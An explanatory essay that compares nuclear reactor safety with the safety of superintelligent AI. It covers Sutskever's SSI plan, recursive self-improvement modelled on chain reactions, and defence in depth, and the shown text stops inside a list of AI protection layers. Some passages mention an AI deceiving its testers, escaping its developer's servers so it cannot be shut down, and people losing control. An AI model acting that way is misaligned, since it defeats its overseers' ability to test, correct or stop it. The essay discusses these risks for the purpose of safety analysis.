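# Nuclear safety as a model for superintelligence, and the safety-first "straight shot" to AGI

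## What Sutskever's comparison and plan claim

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is an American AI company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, an investor who had led AI work at Apple. They planned to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and to sell nothing until it was ready. Sutskever explained what he meant by "safe" by comparing it to nuclear safety.

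Sutskever's comparison to nuclear safety proposes a standard for superintelligence, and his company's plan is a way of meeting it. These are separate claims, so someone can accept the standard and think the plan is hopeless, or like the plan and think reactors are a poor model for software.

### The terms

An AI system's *capabilities* are what it can do, whether or not anyone wants it done, such as writing a working program or breaking into a bank's network. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the intellectual work people do. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every intellectual field. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* that experts expect development to continue past AGI. This is why people in the field discuss AGI and superintelligence together.

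Sutskever has described AGI as something like a co-worker and superintelligence as something far beyond that. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), which he wrote with his colleagues Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. A year later he pictured a huge data centre developing new technology on its own. In that picture no one is conversing with the system, and most of the danger lies in what it does unattended.

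*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, including when nobody can check it, which is the hard part. Developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works only as far as the judges can tell good answers from bad. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led a safety team at OpenAI, warned in 2023 that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so existing techniques would fail at that level. AIwire's *OpenAI Co-Founder Launches Company Dedicated to Safe, Superintelligent AI* (2024) quotes the warning as background to SSI.

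### Where the comparison comes from

The nuclear comparison predates the company. In the May 2023 post, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever named nuclear energy as a familiar example of a technology whose risks people cannot handle merely by reacting to them, and synthetic biology as another. In an interview with Sven Strohband released on 17 July 2023, Sutskever suggested thinking of alignment as an analogue of nuclear safety, according to the transcript in *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*. People build a reactor because they want the energy, he said, but they then have to make sure it will not melt down, even in an earthquake or if somebody drives a truck into it.

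The earthquake and the truck attack are important to the comparison because neither is part of a power station's normal operation. They test how the reactor behaves in bad conditions, so an AI system that has behaved well in ordinary use has not yet passed the equivalent test.

In 2023, Sutskever also applied the comparison only to alignment, the first of the three worries he listed, with the reactor standing for a machine its makers can't control. His second worry was that people with interests of their own would control superintelligences, a problem he hoped the superintelligence itself might help with. His third was a kind of natural selection, in which ideas and organisations keep competing and changing, so a good arrangement may not last even if systems are aligned and no users are malicious.

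The better-known version dates from June 2024, when Sutskever gave Bloomberg's Ashlee Vance an interview about the new company. He said SSI meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'". Internet companies usually call their content moderation teams "trust and safety", as GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* explains. Moderators write rules, remove material that breaks them, get some cases wrong and adjust the rules. They can work that way because a single mistake rarely does irreparable damage. The contrast was probably aimed at OpenAI, since TIME noted in its report on the launch that one of OpenAI's core safety principles was to "be a pioneer in trust and safety".

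According to AIwire's summary, Sutskever also told Bloomberg that SSI would engineer safety into the system itself instead of adding guardrails after the initial development. A typical guardrail is a filter that blocks a chatbot's reply to a dangerous question. The filter doesn't change the underlying model, so anyone who gets round it can use all of the model's capabilities. Engineered-in safety would have to be a property of the model.

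Sutskever also gave a minimum standard, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Launches Venture For Safe Superintelligence*, that a safe superintelligence must not harm humanity "at a large scale". He then spoke of making it a force for good, based on values such as liberty and democracy. This minimum standard is broader than the 2023 reactor comparison. A superintelligence that faithfully carried out a dictator's orders would count as aligned with the dictator, but it could still harm humanity at a large scale.

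Sutskever's minimum standard for safety does not specify how much harm counts as "large" or how unlikely that harm has to be. He told Bloomberg he had a few approaches in mind but did not describe any. Three months later, Reuters asked him how SSI would decide what counts as safe. He replied that the question needed significant research and that he did not want to claim definitive answers yet (*Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup*, 2024).

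GZERO Media objected that the standard is too narrow, and asked whether a system is still safe if it perpetuates racial bias, makes up answers or deceives its users. The objection is fair for bias and made-up answers, which are real harms that a standard built around catastrophe mostly doesn't cover. But a developer who took the nuclear standard seriously would have to treat deception as a central problem, because a system that can deceive its users may also be able to deceive the engineers testing it, which would make their evidence about its safety much less reliable.

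### Three readings of "safe like nuclear safety"

The phrase can be about how bad the harm could be, how engineers should prevent it, or who should have the power to say no. People switch between these meanings, which require very different things of a developer.

As a claim about **severity**, the comparison means that a superintelligence could do about as much harm as people fear from nuclear technology, or more. In a 2023 post, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote of "existential risk", a risk to the survival or the whole future of humanity. A developer who accepts this has to rank catastrophic failures above ordinary faults, spend accordingly, and find problems before they cause a catastrophe. It does not have to use any particular technique or stop selling products. The three also argued in the post that the risks of the systems then on the market were about the size of those of other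 internet technologies, and that special treatment should begin only above a high threshold of capability.

The **method** reading is more demanding, because it requires safety to come from design and analysis before start-up. The builder lists what could go wrong, designs the plant to withstand it, and shows that the plant will do so before anyone switches it on. An AI developer would need its own version of the earthquake and the truck, a design whose behaviour under those conditions it could predict, and the willingness to leave a finished system switched off if the analysis came out badly. It would also have to decide what counts as "start-up". A reactor has a definite moment when the chain reaction first sustains itself, whereas an AI system goes through training, then *internal deployment* (the developer's use of its own unreleased models for its own work), then release to customers.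 For a data centre that invents technology by itself, release is far too late to count as start-up, because the system will already have been at work for some time.

AI developers cannot currently do this in full. In October 2026, Singh reported in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that researchers have yet to find a comprehensive way to guarantee how advanced systems will behave in unfamiliar situations, and that testing can expose failures but cannot prove that none remain. She describes two attempts to get closer. Conjecture, an alignment start-up, has investigated an architecture meant to limit a system's capabilities and make it reason in ways people can follow. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit, is looking for safety mechanisms whose guarantees engineers can analyse before deployment. Both are closer to the method reading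 than a chatbot filter is.

The reading about **institutions** moves the decision outside the company, so a developer that accepts this reading agrees that an outsider can stop it. A firm that wants to run a reactor needs a licence, has to admit inspectors, and bears the burden of proving that the plant is safe. OpenAI's 2023 post went some way in this direction by proposing something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, for any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The new authority would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely developers could deploy their systems. The post suggested that tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable. The IAEA is an imperfect model, since its inspectors mainly check that states are not diverting nuclear material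 to weapons, while national regulators license power reactors.

Sutskever's 2024 comparison was plainly about severity, since his minimum standard concerns large-scale harm. It also covered much of the method of nuclear safety, given the example of a reactor that survives an earthquake and the promise to engineer safety in. It is less clear that he meant to include the institutions. He argued for them at OpenAI, and in the July 2023 interview he again spoke of an international organisation setting standards for very capable systems. But SSI's founding statement mentions no regulator, inspector or licence, which would leave the company to judge the safety of its own system.

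### Three plans that people confuse

In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence announced "the world's first straight-shot SSI lab" and described safety and capabilities as technical problems to tackle "in tandem". It planned to improve capabilities "as fast as possible" but to keep safety in front of them at all times. This is a plan to work on both at once, though readers often take it for a promise to solve safety first and build superintelligence afterwards. The difference affects the arguments for and against the company.

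| Plan | The rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strict sequencing | Advance capabilities only after solving the safety problems they raise | Whether to sell weaker systems on the way |
| Safety kept ahead | Advance both together, with safety always in front | How big the lead must be, and whether to sell anything |
| Straight shot | Develop superintelligence without releasing weaker systems as products on the way | How much safety work to do, and when |

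A developer might learn how to make its systems work alone for months before it knows how to check what they have done. Under strict sequencing, it would set the new technique aside until it had the check. If it only had to keep safety ahead, it could go on refining the technique while colleagues looked for the check, as long as the check was ready before the system. A developer committed only to the straight shot could do either of these or skip the check, because its one promise is not to sell the result until it is a superintelligence.

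Strict sequencing and keeping safety ahead are similar if the steps are small and the required lead is large, but in practice they feel quite different inside a laboratory. A company that follows strict sequencing routinely waits, while one that keeps safety ahead expects to run at full speed and slow down only when safety's lead over capabilities is shrinking. A company taking the second approach needs a way to measure that lead, and SSI has not published one.

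A developer can follow any one of these plans without the others. A secretive laboratory could do no safety research, release nothing for ten years and still be taking a straight shot, while a company with a popular chatbot could keep its safety work ahead of every model it sells. In November 2026 OpenAI, which does release products, proposed something very like strict sequencing, in steps. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026) summarises the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that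 threshold should lie, who would check developers' safeguards, or what would happen to a developer that ignored the threshold.

SSI stated the second and third plans in the table. Read literally, "in tandem" rules out strict sequencing. Sutskever told Reuters in September 2024 that SSI had identified a mountain, that everything known about AI would change again at the top, and that "the most important superintelligence safety work" would take place at that point. This suggests that he did not intend to finish the safety work before the climb. The remark also fits awkwardly with the method reading, under which the analysis comes before start-up and the design must therefore be settled enough to analyse.

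The straight shot had a commercial motive as well as a technical one. Sutskever told Bloomberg, in a passage that Siegler quotes in *'OpenAI Original'*, that SSI's first product would be the safe superintelligence and that the company "will not do anything else up until then". That would keep it out of what he called a "competitive rat race". According to Vance's article, OpenAI too had begun as a research organisation, and the cost of computing power pushed it towards Microsoft's money and towards products that earn revenue. TIME reported that Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in the same month as Sutskever, accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. On this view, having a product puts a company under pressure, and a company without one is freer to be careful. Investors have so far been willing to fund this approach, with SSI's total reported funding at $8 billion by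 October 2026.

Even so, the commitment was softer than the slogan. When Reuters asked whether SSI would release an AI as smart as humans before superintelligence, Sutskever did not say no. He said the question was whether the system was safe and a force for good, that the world would have changed too much by then for him to offer a definitive plan, and that the decision might not be SSI's alone. (By 2025 his view of the straight shot had shifted further.)

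Two questions remain. The first is which parts of nuclear safety have a working counterpart in AI, and which depend on facts about reactors that are not true of software. The second is whether the plan is coherent, which depends on whether a company can know that its safety is still ahead when it releases nothing and advances capabilities as fast as it can.

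## Controlling a chain reaction, and controlling AI that improves AI

In a nuclear chain reaction, each round of fissions supplies the neutrons for the next. AI research may be turning into a similar process, since AI systems now do part of the work of building better ones. Researchers call this loop *recursive self-improvement*. Engineers can hold a reactor's chain reaction steady for months, and their methods provide a fair test of whether anyone could do the same with AI.

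### How a chain reaction grows

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, a process called fission. Fission releases heat and two or three new neutrons, which may split further nuclei, leak out of the reactor or be absorbed by other material. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If k is 0.9, a thousand fissions lead to 900, then to 810, and the reaction dies out. At exactly 1 the reactor is *critical* and its power stays level. Above 1 each generation is larger than the last, so the power grows exponentially.

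The speed of growth depends on how long a generation lasts. In a water-cooled reactor, a neutron released directly by fission lives for roughly 0.0001 seconds (longer in graphite). Suppose that k is 1.001 and that all neutrons behave this way. The power then multiplies by e, about 2.7, every 0.0001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.1 seconds. After one second, it has multiplied ten times and is about 22,000 times higher, which is too fast for any operator to respond.

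Reactors are controllable because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 arrive late. Radioactive fragments of the split nuclei emit them, on average about 13 seconds after the fission. They add about 0.08 seconds (0.0065 × 13 seconds) to the average generation, making it some 800 times longer. At k = 1.001, using this average, the reaction grows e-fold in about 80 seconds. A fuller calculation, which treats the fast-decaying and slow-decaying fragments separately, gives a little under a minute, which is still enough time for people and machinery to act.

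Delayed neutrons slow the growth only while the reaction depends on them. Once k passes about 1.0065, the *prompt* neutrons, which come straight out of fission, can sustain growth on their own, and the reactor is *prompt critical*. At k = 1.0075, the power again multiplies by e about every 0.1 seconds. Raising k by well under 1% can therefore shorten the growth time from a minute to a tenth of a second.

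### How engineers hold it steady

Operators adjust k with control rods of boron, cadmium or another material that absorbs neutrons. Pushing the rods in lowers k, and pulling them out raises it. But much of the moment-to-moment control comes from the core. As uranium fuel heats up, the uranium-238 in it captures more neutrons, so k falls. In most water-cooled power reactors, the water also slows the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium. Water becomes less dense as it heats up, so it slows fewer neutrons and k falls further.

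This is *negative feedback*, and it works without instruments, electricity or anyone noticing a problem. It can be very strong. Operators of TRIGA research reactors push them past prompt critical on purpose, and the heat in the fuel ends the burst of power within a fraction of a second.

In an emergency, operators or automatic systems insert all the rods at once, which is called a *scram*. In many designs, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so they drop in within a few seconds if the power fails. This stops the chain reaction, but the fission fragments keep decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown, this heat is 6 or 7% of the reactor's full power, falling to a little over 1% after an hour and about 0.5% after a day. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 0.5% is 15 megawatts, which can melt the fuel if cooling stops. At Fukushima in 2011, the rods went in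 as designed, but three cores melted after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling. Engineers therefore have to keep cooling a reactor after the chain reaction stops to keep it safe.

### Chicago in 1942 and Chernobyl in 1986

The first reactor had very little of this equipment. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the reactor on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It*. Enrico Fermi's team stacked 45,000 graphite blocks and some 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide under the stands of a rackets court in the middle of Chicago, with no containment building.

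Fermi did have a prediction. His team had already measured a series of smaller piles, all with k below 1. In such a pile, each neutron from an outside source starts a chain that eventually dies out, and the total number of neutrons is 1/(1 − k) times the number the source supplies. That is ten times as many at k = 0.9 and a hundred times as many at k = 0.99. As workers added layers to the Chicago pile, the physicists plotted the inverse of the neutron count. It fell towards zero, and they could extend the line to predict the layer at which the pile would become critical.

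On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team withdrew the last control rod in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Before the final twelve-inch withdrawal, Fermi announced that this time the count would "climb and continue to climb". It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, before he shut the pile down. He had taken k only to about 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical.

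The Chernobyl reactors used graphite to slow the neutrons and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When it boiled, the steam absorbed fewer while the graphite kept slowing them, so k rose. The negative feedback from hot fuel outweighed this effect only at high power. Early on 26 April 1986, operators at reactor 4 were preparing to test whether the turbine could supply emergency power as it spun down. The reactor's power fell far below the planned level, and they withdrew nearly all the control rods to raise it and sustain it. According to the popular history site Damn Interesting, they had also locked out an emergency water system so that it would not interfere with the test.

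In that condition, more power made more steam, which raised the power further. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite sections at the lower ends of the rods pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing material arrived. The power surged, and the reactor exploded within seconds. The physics of k was the same as in Chicago, but the operators at Chernobyl didn't know how their next move would change k, as Fermi had.

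### The loop in AI research

In the AI version of the loop, a system helps researchers find a better training method, that method produces a more capable system, and the new system helps them find the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But ideas get harder to find, and if each gain in research ability leads to a smaller one, the effect fades.

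Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the loop speeds up without outside help. They track *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers can reach the same capabilities with half the computing power. Suppose it rises by 1%. Earlier discoveries may make the next ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms also make AI more capable, which speeds up research. If the two effects together raise the rate of improvement by more than 1%, progress accelerates even with no extra staff or chips. In symbols, the condition is

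ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

where A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, and C is capabilities. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity before the comma changes when the quantity after it rises by 1%.

The threshold of 1 means something different for an AI loop than for a reactor. If a reactor's k is below 1, the chain reaction dies out. An AI loop below 1 still adds to the progress people and chips would have made anyway, and developers keep buying more chips, so progress can be very fast even if the loop never sustains itself.

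Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold using an approach closer to reactor theory. His *recursive reproduction number* is χa/σ, where a measures how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, integration and training, and σ measures how much harder each advance makes the next. When this number is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next.

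In Burtsev's basic model, extra money and computing power speed up progress without changing this number. A developer therefore cannot tell from rapid progress alone that it has crossed the threshold, and it may see no change at first when it does. In one of his illustrative runs, the number never reaches 1, but the loop still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the most extreme run, the gap between AGI and superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to less than six months. He chose the settings to show the range of possible behaviour, and nobody has yet measured the real values.

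### How strong the loop is now

To put numbers on their condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three factors:

- **Return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, which makes this factor about 1.
- **Effect of algorithms on capabilities.** They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmark tests. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points.
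- **Effect of capabilities on research.** This is how much one extra ECI point raises research productivity. It is the factor with the least evidence behind it.

The product exceeds 1 only if an extra ECI point raises research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on this estimate, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic about 15% more productive to reach that threshold.

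The paper roughly estimates the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any more productive. Four-fold growth over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, each gain produces another a little under 0.6 times as large. The total is a bit less than two and a half times the original gain, by the same arithmetic as Fermi's 1/(1 − k).

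The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9% is an average, and recent models have probably helped more per point than early ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, each point would have been worth 19%. The estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year also dates from 2024 and covers only pretraining, the main first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of a tenfold yearly gain across the whole process. Using that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the loop would already exceed.

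Cunningham and colleagues also expect that a loop above the threshold might fall back below it. AI may be good at improving some parts of training and poor at others, so progress would speed up and then stall on the parts that still need people. Some parts have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on the chips is already 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double. Researchers could also run short of data or of computing power for experiments.

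Developers have published other signs that AI is doing more of the research. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic also said that Claude wrote 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding tool. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the previous year's models. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) reproduced.

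These figures measure activity, cost and skill, but the condition depends only on how fast better training methods are found. An engineer who merges eight times as much code is not necessarily finding them eight times as fast. The figures on research decisions come closest to measuring that pace, because choosing the right experiment is a large part of what slows research down. In a July note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, two of the economists called the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in their model. They had found several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but none strong enough to rule out a long and rapid one.

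### What Yudkowsky and Soares draw from reactors

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They use nuclear reactors to show how badly an engineering project can go when a useful process is only a small step from a runaway one. The book puts that margin at 0.65%, beyond which a reactor "explodes". TRIGA reactors can exceed the margin without exploding, so crossing it is dangerous mainly in designs whose feedback cannot bring the reaction back under control in time.

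Yudkowsky and Soares think Chicago Pile-1 was safe because Fermi understood it. Without him, they say, inspectors with a thick rulebook would not have helped, because none of them would have known that a few more bricks could turn a warm pile into a deadly one. They think nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood fission. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler writes that nuclear scientists know the exact multiplication rate at which a reaction runs out of control, while nobody knows at what point an AI system becomes immensely dangerous.

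Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the common objection that every self-reinforcing process hits a limit somewhere. They agree, but say the limit may lie well past the point of disaster. They argue that if scientists cannot agree on where the danger begins, that is a reason to stop adding bricks. They accept that even Fermi might have been wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test expected one isotope of lithium to stay inert, and when it did not, the explosion was three times as large as planned. A comparable surprise in 1942 would have destroyed a city, and they believe one in AI would destroy everything, so they make no exception for careful companies. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* reports that they want even Safe Superintelligence to shut down.

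If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about understanding, the institutional reading of "safe like nuclear safety" is weaker than it looks. A licence protects the public only if the inspector can tell a safe system from a dangerous one. But understanding was not enough at Chernobyl. Soviet specialists had noticed the problem with the rods in 1983, during tests at another plant, yet the operators of reactor 4 still did not know how dangerous their shutdown button could be. Somebody has to pass the knowledge on, and somebody else needs the authority to stop a test when people ignore it. In a passage that Ethics Unwrapped quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares use Chernobyl to argue that when authorities insist a disaster is impossible, people struggle to believe in it even after it has begun.

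Critics have mostly disputed that a runaway would be sudden. Transformer's *Book Review* objects only that the pages on reactors and Chernobyl are out of place. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* objects that most other researchers worried about AI are much less convinced that a single system will rapidly gain the power to defeat all of humanity. Even some fairly extreme forecasts describe several competing systems growing more capable over years, which would give people many chances to catch one misbehaving.

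Soares said on a Clearer Thinking podcast episode, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), that self-improvement was "not central at all" to his case. The loop could make AI dangerous quickly, but an AI system that is smarter than people and has the wrong goals is dangerous however slowly it arrived. An estimate that the loop is still below 1 therefore does little to refute the book. The objection about years of warning is relevant to the book's argument if people would recognise the warnings and could still act on them.

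### Measuring the loop

Burtsev's number and the economists' condition are candidates for the AI loop's k, but so far nobody can measure either the way Fermi measured k. Fermi kept his neutron source constant and changed one thing at a time, a layer of bricks or a few inches of rod. He also knew from theory what line his readings should follow. An AI laboratory changes its staff, chips, data and models all at once, and there is no established theory of how much more research a smarter model will do.

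To improve measurement, Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest randomised trials to measure how much extra research a more capable model produces. A company that does not release its models could run such trials privately.

A company's own reading might still be misleading. Burtsev shows that several laboratories can each be below the threshold but above it together, because each learns from the others' advances. Suppose that each of two laboratories has a number of 0.7 from its own work and gains 0.4 from its rival's. Their combined number is 1.1. The same thing happens when two subcritical piles of uranium are pushed together.

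Another, larger difference is that the economists' condition covers only how fast AI improves, which is separate from how dangerous it is. For a reactor of known design, k and the power level give operators much of the information they need to judge how close they are to an accident. An AI developer could know the exact strength of its feedback loop and still not know whether its current model can deceive its testers or escape from its servers.

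### The delay in the loop

AI research has a delay like the one from delayed neutrons. An improvement has to pass through testing and training before it produces a better research system, and Burtsev assumes this takes six months in most of his examples. The delay limits how fast the loop can run. If his number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of a small gain cannot double faster than every six months, however much computing power the developer adds.

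Six months is much longer than a minute, but AI developers' advantage over reactor operators may not last. Nobody can speed up radioactive decay, whereas companies use AI researchers partly to shorten the development cycle. Some improvements already skip most of that cycle. Better software tools around an existing model, for example, can help the next day, with no new training run. If quick improvements like these ever became enough to sustain the loop alone, developers would have something like prompt criticality, and most of the delay would be gone.

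The growing difficulty of research and the shortage of chips give the AI loop some negative feedback. But neither responds to danger the way hot fuel responds to rising power, and companies spend billions of dollars trying to overcome both. A more capable model also earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power and leads to a still more capable model. This feedback is positive, like the steam at Chernobyl, but much slower.

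### Whether there is a safe state to shut down to

Stopping the loop looks easier than stopping a reactor. If a developer turns off the computers that run its research agents and training jobs, its own part of the loop stops at once, with no decay heat to remove. The trained model remains as a file of numbers, which does no harm while nobody runs it. Unlike spent fuel, however, the file does not become less dangerous with time. Anyone who steals or restarts it gets its full capabilities, and other laboratories may have kept going in the meantime.

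A shutdown also has to come before the system can prevent it. Adler worries that a misaligned superintelligence could escape its developer's computers and spread across the internet, after which there would be nothing to unplug. He argues that a plan to notice the misalignment early and switch the system off would itself have to work the first time it mattered. He is torn, because he thinks extra safeguards should make a system more robust, but he would not want to rely on them so heavily. Chernobyl gives some support to his caution, since the emergency rods had stopped reactors of that type many times but failed in a condition for which nobody had made them safe.

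Anthropic has the same concern about speed and control. Its *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems, and that securing and monitoring those systems would matter much more once they could build their own successors. The same applies to the off switch, because a successor that nobody has examined might not respond to it as its predecessor did.

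Wide use also makes an AI system harder to switch off. Once hospitals, banks or armies depend on it, turning it off does damage, and somebody has to keep their services running, much as engineers have to keep cooling a reactor after a scram. SSI's plan has an advantage here, because a company with no customers has nobody outside who depends on its model and fewer copies to track down. It could stop without much harm to anyone but its investors.

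## Layers of protection, and failures that defeat several at once

Nuclear engineers assume that any single protection, including the ability to shut the plant down, will fail one day. They therefore arrange several in a row, each designed to handle what the previous one missed. They call this *defence in depth*. It works well if the protections fail for different reasons, but a single event that can defeat them all makes it much less effective.

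### Five levels and four barriers

The standard account of layered protection is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It divides a plant's protections into five levels, each of which takes effect when the one before it fails.

| Level | Purpose | Example at a power plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Builders use proven materials and make parts stronger than normal running requires |
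| 2 | Detect faults and return the plant to normal | An automatic system cuts the reactor's power when the coolant gets too hot |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | A coolant pipe breaks, and emergency pumps keep water flowing over the core |
| 4 | Limit accidents worse than designers planned for | Staff bring in fresh water from any source they can find, or vent the containment through filters |
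| 5 | Protect people outside after a large release | Authorities tell residents to shelter or leave, and restrict local food |

The levels are mostly things that people and machines do to protect the physical barriers between the radioactive material and the public. A water-cooled reactor has four of these barriers. The first is the solid fuel, which holds most of the radioactive fragments, and the second is the cladding, a metal tube around the fuel. The third is the steel vessel and pipes of the cooling system, which enclose the fuel rods, and the fourth is the containment, which encloses the cooling system. If cooling fails, heat can melt the fuel and its cladding and then breach the vessel, so a single cause can make the barriers fail one after another.

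The advisory group puts prevention first, because a plant behaves less predictably the further it gets from normal operation. It also says that operators may not keep a plant running without one of its protections on the grounds that the others still work, and that designers may not use emergency measures to make up for a poor design.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose a plant has two emergency cooling systems, which engineers call *trains*, and either can cool the core alone. Each train fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both trains fail when needed is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

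Now suppose that a tenth of each train's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire, a bad batch of valves or a mistake in the maintenance instructions. These *common-cause failures* happen on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of demands. The other failures, 0.009 for each train, coincide on 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of demands. In total, both trains fail on 0.001081 of demands, or about once in 900. That is roughly eleven times as often as in the simple calculation, although each train is as reliable as before.

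A third train of the same kind would hardly help. All three would fail together once in a million demands if their failures were independent, but because the shared cause that disables two trains also disables the third, adding it only improves the figure from about once in 900 to once in 1,000. If engineers instead cut failures with a shared cause from a tenth of all failures to a hundredth, two trains would fail together only about once in 5,000 demands. Engineers therefore put trains in separate rooms, give them separate power supplies and sometimes use different designs, such as one electric pump and one steam-driven pump.

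Counting layers of protection can be misleading. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident in January 1961, when an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation sequence. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms, and the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless. Only the fourth, a simple low-voltage switch, prevented a nuclear explosion.

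### One flood at Fukushima

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan and cut all six power lines into the Fukushima Daiichi plant. At first, the plant's layers of protection worked as designed. The running reactors shut down automatically. The emergency diesel generators then started and supplied the power the reactors needed, according to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* by TEPCO, the plant's operator.

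Then the tsunami came over the sea walls, which were too low, and flooded the diesel generators and some of the backup batteries. The generators stood lower and nearer to sea level than those at other Japanese plants, according to Gil's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, written for the IAEA. Only one on-site supply of alternating current survived, according to *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), a guide for regulators from the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). The tsunami also left the plant unable to send its waste heat to the sea. The instruments eventually failed too, so the operators could not see what was happening inside the reactors as three cores melted.

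The NEA concluded that the protections across the first four levels were not independently effective, even though the plant appeared to have three layers of power supply: outside power, generators and batteries. The earthquake and tsunami also weakened the fifth level by damaging the facilities and communications that the off-site emergency response depended on.

The IAEA's advisers had warned of this kind of failure fifteen years earlier, saying that a flood could cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it at the same time. The tsunami also reached Fukushima Daini, Onagawa and Tokai Daini, which all shut down safely, according to *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter*, although Daini needed replacement pump motors, some of which arrived by helicopter. At Daiichi, a surviving generator at reactor 6 supplied power to reactor 5. The remedy for the other reactors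 would have been fairly ordinary. Ee and colleagues say the owner should have waterproofed some of the backup power or moved it to higher ground.

The people involved also shared a fault. The IAEA's report on the accident, which Gil quotes, found a widespread assumption in Japan that such an accident was "simply unthinkable". Plant operators accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. A regulator adds a layer of protection only if it is likely to notice what the operator has missed, and here both overlooked the same risk.

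### Layers around an AI system

An AI developer can also arrange its protections in layers, running roughly from prevention to damage control:

- **Training** tries to give the model the goals its developers intend.
- **Testing** looks for dangerous behaviour before anyone relies on the model.
- **Monitoring** watches what the model does in use and, where possible, how it reasons.
- **Security** limits which computers, accounts and tools the model can reach, and keeps outsiders from stealing it.
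- **Emergency response** covers what the developer, its customers and governments do when everything else has failed, such as shutting the model down and warning people at risk.

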